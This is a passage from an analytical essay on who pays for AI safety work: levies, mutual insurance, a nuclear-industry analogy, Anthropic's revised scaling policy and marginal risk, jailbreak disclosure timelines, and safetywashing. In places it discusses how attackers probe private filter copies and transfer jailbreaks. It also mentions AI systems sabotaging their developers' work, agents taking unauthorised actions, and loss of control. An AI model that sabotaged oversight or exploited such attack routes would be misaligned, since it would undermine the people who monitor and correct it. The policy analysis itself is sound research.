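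OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could already warn one another through the Forum, so the Paris Call adds most if their alerts reach the other signers. A promise limited to serious incidents might not have covered United's near miss, which hurt nobody, and an alert sent only after the TWA crash would have come too late for its passengers.

### Work that governments can pay for

A government can pay for shared tools out of taxes and let everybody use them, which avoids Gomez's objection. The UK's AI Security Institute did this with Inspect, testing software released in May 2024. A researcher chooses the tasks, how the model should attempt them, which tools it may use, and how to score the answers. Anyone can then run the same test on another model. Anthropic built Petri, which it also shared with the field, on top of Inspect.

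Governments also know things that labs don't. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The agency's experts gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which helped the company tell a dangerous question from a student's question about reactors. The filter labeled 96 percent of conversations correctly in early tests, and Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum. A private lab could hardly have drawn up that list alone, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

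Governments can also pay for research that no company wants to fund, as several do through the Alignment Project. Britain started the team that became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023. That was a large sum for a public research team, but Anthropic spent about as much on compute and infrastructure every two or three days in the first half of 2026.

Blomquist and colleagues examine AI safety as a *global* public good. Governments underpay for such goods because a country that pays for one shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Like a dominant lab, a country acting alone pays for only a fraction of the ideal amount, equal to its share of the benefit. If benefits are proportional to economic output, Britain would pay for about 3 percent of that amount and the United States for about a quarter. The United States is therefore the country most likely to fund AI safety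 alone, but it did not sign the Paris Call, and its president has called warnings about AI "a hoax".

Defenders of the labs reply that public bodies are slow and lack access to the newest models. Access does depend largely on the labs' consent. The British institute has examined leading models, including GPT-5.5, which it tested on its own simulated computer network, and Meserole notes that many developers have voluntary arrangements with the US government. A May brief from the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes such exchanges as informal and "shaped by mutual agreement". A lab can therefore withhold the model that most needs examining, such as the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

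A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organisations. None has passed, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. By comparison, in 2026 a Chinese model needed only about eight months to nearly match Anthropic's Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

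The complaint that joint and public bodies are slow is fair for work that has to keep up with each new model. Slowness matters much less for testing software, which outlasts the models it tests, or for a research programme that will take five years anyway.

### Making every developer pay

A compulsory fund stops developers from using shared work without paying for it, which neither a voluntary club nor a national treasury does. In the earlier example of five identical labs, a month of a researcher's time costs $100,000, and the labs acting separately pay for ten months in total. If a law made them split the cost of a common fund equally, each lab would pay $20,000 towards each additional month. Its own gain from another month stays above $20,000 until the fund has bought fifty. Each lab, considering only its own gain, would therefore want the fund to buy fifty months, which is also the best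 total for the five labs together.

A voluntary fund of that size would collapse because each lab would gain by leaving. Each member pays $1 million for its share of the fifty months. If one lab leaves, the other four will cut the total to forty, because they no longer count the leaver's gain. The leaver saves $1 million and loses research worth about $223,000 to it, a net gain of about $777,000. Each of the remaining four then has the same incentive to leave, and so on until one lab pays for ten months alone. Compulsory membership prevents this by stopping labs from leaving and letting others pay.

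The result depends on who sets the size of the fund. If three of the five labs see no value in shared safety work, which is how Karnofsky describes much of the industry, they will outvote the other two and the fund will get nothing. Even if all five were keen, they would stop at fifty months, though the best total for society might be a hundred or a thousand. So a law that makes labs contribute but lets them choose the amount would solve only part of the problem.

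The simplest version is a levy on developers' revenue. A levy of 0.1 percent would have raised about $16 million from Anthropic alone for the first half of 2026. By comparison, the Frontier Model Forum reported allocating "more than $10 million" in nearly three years. That rate would hardly slow a leading lab, though it would be harder on a developer with large sales and no profits.

In his December 2025 paper on insurance, Cristian Trout suggests another way to compel labs. Governments could require frontier developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, with rules that encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The requirement would not cover routine claims, and it would bar a lab from setting up an insurer that covers only that lab, since such an insurer would gain nothing from making other labs safer.

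A mutual insurer that covers every lab has a reason to pay for research that no lab would fund alone. In the earlier example, no company would pay $30 million for a method that saved it only $10 million, and neither would an insurer with one client. A mutual covering all five companies would save $50 million in claims, so it would pay for the method. It could also charge careless labs more and refuse to cover a lab that wouldn't let its inspectors in. A levy on revenue does neither, since it charges careful and careless labs the same rate.

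The drawback is that an insurer considers only the losses it may have to pay for. If a policy covers losses up to $10 billion, a disaster that does $500 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $10 billion. The insurer will still want to prevent both, but it has no financial reason to spend extra on preventing the larger one. It would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a mutual's owners would prefer a low estimate. Research on the very worst outcomes therefore needs public money, or at least a public body that tells the fund to spend on it.

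### What the nuclear industry built after Three Mile Island

American nuclear companies came close to the arrangement Trout has in mind. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams inspect every plant about once every two years and rate it from 1 to 5. The institute doesn't publish the ratings, but it shares them with the heads of the other companies at a private annual meeting.

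Nuclear companies can't easily refuse to join the institute, because federal rules require them to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident, and the industry's mutual insurer covers only members. The insurer also charges less for plants with good ratings. Under a separate law, if an accident at one reactor does more damage than its owner's insurance covers, the owners of all other reactors have to help pay, so each company has a financial stake in how the others run their plants.

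James Ellis, then the institute's chief executive, described the results in 2010 to the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In the early 1980s a typical American plant had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year and ran at 63 percent of its capacity. By 2010 a typical plant had none and ran at 91 percent. Ellis was praising his own organisation, and equipment, training and federal regulation also improved over those years. But the drop from seven shutdowns to zero is large enough that peer inspection probably caused some of it.

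Persuasion by peers had its limits. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting much change. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's criticism carried far more weight after that. It wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top managers soon left.

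AI labs would be harder to organise than nuclear companies were. Most nuclear companies of that period sold power in their own territories, so they lost no customers by helping each other run their plants. Labs compete for the same customers and researchers, and they may be able to copy what an inspector sees. The nuclear institute also needed to cover only one country's reactors. An American mutual for AI would miss DeepSeek and Z.ai unless the law made insurance a condition of selling in the United States, and it could do little about open weights that people download and run. These differences are reasons to expect less from an AI version and not to leave it to the labs' goodwill.

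### Which body should do what

An industry body is well suited to sharing new warnings because the labs hold the information, leaks can help attackers, and a jailbreak may matter for only a few weeks. The Frontier Model Forum could do this job well if it admitted every serious developer, including companies its members dislike.

AI labs should not investigate one another's accidents, because they share an interest in looking safe. Near misses should go to an agency that, like NASA in the aviation scheme, has the legal power to protect whoever reports them and no power to punish. Tests that decide whether a model is fit for release should belong to a body with nothing to gain from the result. That could be a public institute or a standards authority that a regulator supervises, as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. Three policy experts stress in the Council on Foreign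 Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) that the success of such a body will depend on choices made at the design stage. Who may overrule it is surely one of the most important of those choices. Taxpayers are the natural funders of free testing software and of anything that draws on classified knowledge.

A levy or a mutual suits long, expensive research that improves nobody's product, such as work on controlling AI systems that people can't trust. A mutual would also be good at checking how labs contain their internal models, since it could demand access as a condition of insurance and would lose money if it missed a problem.

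All of these bodies would have to hire from the same few hundred people who do this work at the labs. The nuclear institute eased a similar shortage by borrowing engineers from its member companies, and the engineers later returned with what they had learned at other plants. A lab with ten researchers could lend two for six months and keep the other eight on its new model. It can do that today with the British institute, if the institute accepts them, but not with a levy-funded research centre or a mutual insurer, neither of which any legislature has yet required.

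## Whether the leading lab or the least careful one sets the risk

A lab that lends two of its ten researchers to a shared body still has to decide what the other eight should do. If the lab's own models carry much of the total risk, those eight should probably keep working on them. If most of the risk comes from a careless rival, they may do more good by developing something the rival will use. The choice also depends on how the efforts of separate developers combine.

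### Three ways in which efforts combine

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds part of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest part, so raising any other part achieves nothing. He contrasted the island with a city whose missile batteries all fire at one incoming missile. One hit saves the city, however many batteries miss. Economists had usually assumed that everyone's contributions simply add up. AI safety has examples of all three:

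| How efforts combine | Example | What one careful lab can achieve alone |
|---|---|---|
| They add up | Each lab that monitors its own AI agents makes an accident somewhere less likely | Some reduction in the total risk |
| The weakest sets the level | Someone who wants help with a biological weapon tries one model after another until one answers | Nothing, unless its own model was the easiest to misuse |
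| The best one suffices | A lab finds a reliable way to detect deception in models and publishes it | A great deal, if others use the method |

The earlier calculation of how much shared work labs would do assumed that their efforts add up. Hirshleifer found that people have less reason to free-ride when the weakest effort sets everyone's protection, because nobody on the island can rely on a neighbour's wall. They have more reason to free-ride when the best effort is enough, because they can leave the job to whoever is strongest. But he assumed that all the islanders wanted to stay dry. If one of them doesn't mind getting wet, his part of the wall will stay low, and his neighbours can protect themselves only by building it for him. Shared safety tools are an attempt to do the same for a careless developer, but they fail if that developer won't use them.

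### An example with five developers

Suppose, with invented figures, that four developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 10 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the probability that none of the five causes one is 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or about 86.5 percent, so the probability that at least one does is about 13.5 percent.

One of the careful labs can either halve its own risk or develop a shared measure that cuts risk by a tenth at every developer that adopts it. The middle column below shows the results for accidents. The last column covers misuse, using the same percentages as the chance that an attacker gets what they need from each developer's model. The attacker picks the easiest model, so the risk equals the highest percentage.

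| What happens | Risk of an accident | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 13.5% | 10% |
| A careful lab halves its own risk | 13.1% | 10% |
| All five adopt the shared measure | 12.2% | 9% |
| All but the fifth adopt it | 13.2% | 10% |
| The fifth developer halves its own risk | 8.7% | 5% |

For accidents, the shared measure does three times as much good as the careful lab's work on its own models if everyone adopts it, but slightly less good than that work if the fifth developer ignores it. If the other four are sure to adopt it, the shared measure is the better choice as long as the fifth is more than about 9 percent likely to adopt it too. For misuse, the careful lab's work on its own models does no good, and the shared measure helps only if the fifth developer adopts it.

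The lab with the 10 percent risk should work on its own models, since halving that risk would lower the total risk by nearly five percentage points. However, few labs are likely to think they are the least careful.

Real risks may not be independent. Suppose a flaw in a common training method causes all of them, so that the careful labs' models fail only when the fifth developer's model fails too. The total risk of an accident is then 10 percent, and a careful lab that halves its own risk doesn't reduce it at all. Fixing the common flaw would reduce the total risk substantially, but only if the fifth developer used the fix.

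### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the total risk depends on other developers too. Anthropic had promised in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But it could lower those safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent ones.

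Version 3.0 dropped the promise, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, explains why. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

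Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change. Its models had come close to some danger thresholds without clearly passing them, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research organisation RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

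The policy now has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep filters at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, along with access controls and rewards for reporting jailbreaks | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
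| AI helps well-funded teams develop new weapons of this kind | Apply equally strong protections to more kinds of request, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, which probably requires security against state hackers |
| AI systems with access to sensitive work sabotage it | Report on the models' behaviour, the monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
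| AI automates AI research | Log all critical development work and have AI check the logs, test alignment, and pursue ambitious security research | Make strong arguments that neither states nor company insiders could misuse the models, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |

Anthropic's plan is mostly work on its own models. Anthropic says it will promote the standards it recommends for the whole industry by setting an example, solving technical problems and lobbying, but it can't commit to following them if other labs don't. It expects to meet them anyway for known weapons and sabotage. It makes no such prediction for new weapons or automated research, where the attackers it would have to stop include well-funded teams and states.

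Anthropic sets goals for its plan in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. It grades these goals publicly but does not treat them as binding. One goal was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished this on October 6, nearly three months early. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the think tank GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or investment for these goals. That would give outsiders a firm figure for part of Anthropic's work on its own models.

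### Marginal risk and promises that depend on rivals

Marginal risk is the risk one lab's models add, given the risk that other developers' models already pose. Under the new policy, Anthropic can use it to justify going ahead even when it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high. But its next regular Risk Report must then cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
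- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what good it expects to do by carrying on
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, must also approve it. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether marginal risk played a major role.

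In the example of the five developers, one careful lab's models raise the total risk of an accident from 12.7 to 13.5 percent. This marginal risk of about 0.9 points is almost as much as the 1 percent the lab would carry if it were the only developer, so its rivals' carelessness is hardly an excuse. For misuse, however, the lab's marginal risk is zero, because the attacker would use the fifth developer's model anyway.

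A leading lab can also add to the risk from its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Rivals may race harder after a leading lab's release or train their models on its output. If this raised the fifth developer's risk from 10 to 11 percent, the total risk of an accident would rise by nearly one percentage point, more than the careful lab's own models add. Anthropic's four subjects don't include this effect, so a report could follow the policy and still understate the company's marginal risk.

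An appendix to the policy contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay as long as necessary to match their safety.
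- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that comes with a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in progress. The promises to delay therefore don't cover a weaker model that could still help someone make a biological weapon. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind Anthropic, though the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

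### The defence of the change

Karnofsky (2026), who led the policy's rewrite after pushing for it for about a year, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a lab can spend a long time unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite paying for a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a lab that stopped work during such a period would seem to be raising a false alarm, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

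Karnofsky also thinks the old promise made Anthropic's assessments less reliable. If the company had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. This is a good argument for separating risk measurement from the decision about what to do, but a weaker one for giving up the promise, because an outside body could have measured the risk.

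Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to stop if others were going ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem" (quoted by Mowshowitz). A lab could add no misuse risk if an equally capable model with weaker filters were already available, but it could hardly avoid adding some risk of accidents with its own models. Kaplan, Amodei and senior staff at other labs have since signed a petition for tools to slow AI development deliberately (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

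### Whether every lab can point to the others

Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to use its rivals' behaviour as a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead whenever stopping would be expensive. He notes that the old escape clause applied only if a rival was about to pass a threshold, whereas Anthropic is now willing to pass one first. He exaggerates a little, since Anthropic promises to hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead. But the leading labs are close in capability and keep their best models secret, so clear evidence of a lead will be rare.

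Arithmetic supports his main point. Suppose two of the five developers, rather than one, have models that give an attacker a 10 percent chance of success. If either withdrew its model, the attacker would use the other, so each of the two can truthfully claim that it adds no marginal risk. If both withdrew, the attacker's chance would fall to 1 percent, so together they add nine percentage points.

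Other labs do reason this way. Around the time of the change, the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Future of Life Institute observes that when labs endorse a pause, they do so only on the condition that companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can check. None has promised to go first. Reviewers for the institute's AI Safety Index called the weakened promises a "moving goalpost", and the institute recommends that Anthropic restore its commitment to pause.

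Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the promise, because breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They also doubt that a report admitting high risk would alarm people as much as a pause would. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they would rather it be honest than maintain a promise it wasn't going to follow. They approve of the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and note that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. On balance their view became more positive, though they worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat without publishing similar reports.

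Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause. On November 30 the company delayed the release of its next model by six weeks to improve its protections, and Amodei said he could extend the delay in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Six weeks is not very long, and investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost much. But the delay does show that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without waiting for its rivals, which a lab whose excuse always applied would never need to do.

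### Misuse

For misuse, the leading lab sets the risk until the least careful developer's models are capable enough to do the damage, and then that developer does. How long the leader's safeguards matter therefore depends on how far behind the other developers are, especially those releasing open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

The Mozilla report put the lag of Chinese open-weight models at four months, but the figure depends on the starting date. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos at exploiting security flaws about four months after such models became generally available, but eight months after Anthropic first had one. The longer figure is more useful for estimating how much time the leading lab has to prepare everyone else.

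A general index can also be a misleading measure of misuse risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell further behind the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index between October and December, but it did not become any less dangerous. The risk of misuse depends on whether a freely available model can do a particular dangerous task, and a new release from a leading lab doesn't change that.

The developers close behind also appear to do less testing. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F for risk assessment and xAI got a D−, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. The institute found that xAI had published no data on whether its models could do AI research. The grades cover only tests that companies have carried out, but the institute relied partly on what companies disclose. Of the four that failed, only Z.ai returned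 the institute's survey, so the others may have done tests they haven't disclosed. The index doesn't grade Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI.

All this supports field-wide work on misuse, but careless developers may not adopt a shared filter, and anyone who downloads open weights can run them without it. Work that makes an attack less harmful, whichever model the attacker uses, is more dependable. The leader's safeguards gave defenders time, and Project Glasswing used part of the eight months for such work. But many defenders were unable to use that time, and open-source maintainers have patched only a small share of the flaws reported to them.

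A leading lab would still be unwise to neglect its own filters. They are the main obstacle to misuse of a new ability during the lag, and they may be weaker than they look. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed in a reply to Karnofsky that about ten hours of effort would jailbreak practically any model. He admitted he had thought about the question for only around five hours, and Anthropic's testers spent far longer on its newest filters without finding a universal jailbreak. But if he is right, an attacker could jailbreak the leading lab's model and would have little need to look for a careless developer.

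### Loss of control

The risks from different developers' models add up, because an AI system that escapes control escapes from its own developer, not from whichever developer has the weakest safeguards. A careful lab therefore always reduces the total risk by making its own models safer. The leading labs also encounter new dangers first. Most of the serious incidents of 2026 happened inside them, sometimes with models they had no plans to release. Anthropic expects the greatest near-term risk of sabotage to come from systems that big AI companies use heavily in their own work, because those systems could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their safety.

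A leading lab is also likely to be the first to have models that can automate AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence (Anthropic (2026)). In September, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If the leading lab's models are the first to need a solution, the lab can't rely on a rival to share one.

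Less careful developers catch up, though, and the lag again determines how much risk they add. Suppose the leading lab's models gain a dangerous ability on January 1, and a careless developer's models gain it later but are three times as likely to cause a catastrophe in any month. If the lag is eight months, the careless developer's models have the ability for four months that year and add as much risk as the leader's do in twelve. If the lag is four months, they add twice as much. In the second year they add three times as much in either case, unless the leader has moved on to models with more dangerous abilities, as leading labs usually do.

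A leading lab has a strong case for assigning its next researcher to contain its newest models, and for publishing the methods that work before other labs reach the same abilities. A lab a year behind has a weaker case, because its models raise problems that others have already faced. It would do better to adopt their methods than to invent its own. Open-weight models make the problem harder, because thousands of people may run them as agents and most have no monitoring team.

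### Measurements that would settle it

For misuse, the most useful measurement would be the time that skilled testers need to get forbidden help from each developer's best model. The same people would have to try the same questions on every model, and be allowed to retrain the open-weight ones. If they needed a thousand hours for the leaders' models and an afternoon for an open-weight model, the least careful developer would set the risk. If they needed about ten hours for every model, the leaders would have a good reason to improve their own filters. Police and security agencies could add figures on which models criminals have used, although developers have few records of how people use models on their own computers.

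Estimates of the lag should give a separate figure for each dangerous capability, such as writing a working cyberattack or designing a pathogen, and should count from the date a lab first uses a model internally. Only the labs know that date, but they could give it to an evaluator in confidence if they did not want to publish it.

For loss of control, labs would need to report how many serious unauthorised actions their agents take per million tasks, including tasks in training and internal use. Anthropic's figure of one blocked decision in 47,000 is a start, but it depends on what the monitoring system blocks, so a lab with poor monitoring would report fewer incidents. Evaluators could correct for this by staging a known number of incidents and counting how many each lab catches. If a lab caught half of them, its true rate would probably be about twice its reported rate.

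Labs could also test the charge that each uses the others' releases to excuse its own. A lab that justifies a release by its marginal risk could name the rival models it is comparing against and estimate the risk if both its own model and those were withdrawn. A regulator who found two labs citing each other's models could then ask both to hold back at the same time.

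## What a lab and the public can lose when safety work is shared

A lab may conclude that most of the risk comes from other developers' models and still hesitate to share its safety work. Attackers can read published safety papers too. A method that makes a rival's model safer may also make it more capable, or help the rival win customers who had chosen the lab for its safety. Some kinds of cooperation between competitors are also illegal.

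### Help for attackers

Suppose the imaginary lab writes 200 questions to test whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Good questions concentrate on the steps where amateurs go wrong, so an amateur could learn from a published list which steps those are. Publishing a defence carries a similar risk. If the lab releases the trained filter that guards its model, an attacker can try thousands of messages on a private copy, unobserved, and send the real model only the ones that got through.

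Publishing a test can ruin it even if no attacker reads it. Developers train models on text from the internet, so published questions and answers tend to end up in the training data. A good score means little if the model has memorised the test. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by a trainee in the MATS programme, also mentions the possibility that a model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people may become more likely to do so itself, an effect the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". He suggests filtering such accounts out of the training data, which would let researchers go on publishing them.

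People who look for flaws in software have faced the same problem for decades. They usually tell the software's maker, give it time to fix the flaw, and then publish. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. The deadline matters because companies can be slow without one. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that, at any given moment, software makers were about two and a half times as likely to release a patch once a flaw was public.

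The same approach suits a jailbreak that works on several labs' models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four rivals each need three weeks to fix it, and that attackers have a 5 percent chance each week of discovering it independently. If the lab publishes immediately, attackers can use it for three weeks. If the lab tells the rivals privately and publishes after the fix, the chance that attackers learn of it before the fix is 14 percent, or about 21 percent if each rival has a 2 percent chance of leaking it. If the lab tells nobody and the rivals never notice the flaw, the chance that attackers discover it passes 50 percent within 14 weeks and reaches 93 percent within a year.

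Security engineers also assume that attackers will learn how a system works, so they try to rely on a small secret they can change, such as a key. A lab can do something similar by publishing how a filter works and how often it fails while keeping the trained filter private, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers. The comparison is imperfect, because an attacker who knows the method can train a rough copy and practise on it.

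Telling the developer first works best when most users will eventually install the patch. With an open-weight model, they may never do so, because the developer can release corrected weights but can't change copies that people have already downloaded or retrained. If the flaw endangers the person running the model, for example by letting a stranger take over an agent, that person will probably want the new version. But if the flaw lets the user get help with a crime, a criminal will keep the old copy.

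A lab that finds such a flaw should still warn the developer and the companies that run the model for customers, because those companies can put filters around it. It should be much slower to publish working details, even after 90 days, because they may also help people attack closed models. The details often add little risk for the open-weight model itself, since anybody can remove its safeguards by retraining it. But in 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere found that attacks they had developed on open-weight models also worked on closed ones, including ChatGPT. They told the companies before publishing.

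It is hard to tell how often attackers benefit from published safety work, since criminals rarely cite their sources.

### Safety methods that make models more capable

Many safety methods make a model more reliable at doing what people ask, which is also what customers pay for. Suppose an office agent deletes the wrong files in one task out of fifty, so few businesses use it. A published method then cuts the rate to one in 5,000, and businesses give the agent a thousand times as many tasks. It now deletes the wrong files in ten times as many tasks as before. Any rarer and more serious fault that the method didn't fix also has a thousand times as many chances to appear.

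*Safetywashing* (2024) tested how closely safety scores follow general ability. The title means presenting ordinary progress in capabilities as progress in safety. The researchers combined language models' results on a range of capability tests into a single score that captured as much of the difference between the models as possible. They then checked whether models that ranked high on this score also ranked high on each safety test. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

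About half of the safety tests turned out to track general capability and the computing power used in training:

| Correlation with general capability | What the safety tests measured |
|---|---|
| High | Alignment, truthfulness, supervision of systems more capable than the supervisor, and resistance to a fixed set of misleading inputs |
| Fairly low | Bias, resistance to attacks that adapt to the model, and whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy |
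| Negative (more capable models did worse) | Flattery, and the risk of helping to make weapons |

Newer models' greater capability can explain the negative result for weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-5 can produce a weapon design and GPT-2 can't.

The 2024 results in *Safetywashing* show that more capable models often get better safety scores. A lab deciding whether to publish a safety method needs to know whether it will make a rival's model more capable, which these results can't show. But they do give the lab reason to be suspicious of a new method that improves only the scores that rise with capability anyway. *Safetywashing* also calls alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research", a claim that correlations between test scores can hardly establish.

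Later evidence is less consistent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, reports a correlation between capability and safety of −0.45 for its original 21 models and +0.07 for 19 newer ones. Among models from the same organisation, it averaged −0.14 for misaligned behaviour and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks. With so few models, none of these figures is precise. One jailbreak test could not distinguish between 11 of its 22 models, because all 11 refused every request.

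The audit also found that models from different organisations could have similar capability scores and quite different safety scores. This suggests that a developer can make a model safer without making it much more capable, so a lab should be able to find safety methods that give its rivals little benefit beyond safety. Training from human feedback, which helped turn language models into popular products, is probably an extreme case of a safety method with other benefits.

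### Losing a selling point

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". Such competition gives a lab a reason to do safety work but also a reason to hide it. If a bank buys Claude because it is hard to trick, Anthropic loses that advantage once OpenAI can copy the technique behind it.

The essay on closed-door research suggests other motives for what it calls "safety hoarding". A lab might hold a method back until a law requires something like it, then comply while its rivals are still catching up. It might hide a method that works but costs too much, because critics would ask why the lab wasn't using it. It might also withhold a paper that describes a danger without offering a solution, because publishing it would be bad publicity.

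The evidence that labs act on these motives is thin. The essay relies on a newspaper report and a few accounts from current and former employees, several of them anonymous:

- **OpenAI:** Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on extreme risks does get published. Steven Adler, who had left, recalled resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks.
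- **Google DeepMind:** The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said it had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.
- **Anthropic:** Two researchers, one of them speaking in 2023, said that the company doesn't publish everything. One described staff as generally very free to publish, though teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

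This evidence doesn't show how much safety research goes unpublished. Google DeepMind's embargo was not specifically about safety, and French-Owen described a company focused on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm, where much of the work may not suit a paper. The essay says with confidence that labs keep some safety research private. It gives the reasons with much less certainty, saying that dull ones such as lack of time probably explain most of it.

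More direct evidence comes from the driverless car industry. The essay cites a 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry about sharing crash data. Interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge, and one called data "the new gold". AI labs may feel this pressure less than carmakers do for now, because car buyers already demand safety.

More recently, Anthropic cut evidence from METR's October report because the evidence might help other developers. OpenAI, however, lets any employee propose a misalignment incident for publication. A similar policy for research could require a lab to record why it is holding back a finished safety paper and when it will reconsider.

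A lab may also overestimate what it would lose by publishing. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, so a lab that wants to use safety as a selling point has to show them evidence. It could publish its test results and keep the method secret, but customers have less reason to believe results that nobody else can reproduce. The method may not stay secret for long, either. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, quoted in the essay, said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally".

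Secrecy makes labs repeat one another's work and leaves outside researchers guessing which problems the labs are already working on. The essay argues that secrecy can also help, because developers who can't borrow safety methods have to build their own safety teams, and those teams may understand the methods better. But some developers may go without, as xAI appears to have done.

### Agreements between competitors

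Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central US antitrust law, bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up markets, as illegal "per se", meaning that the companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the good they do for competition against the harm.

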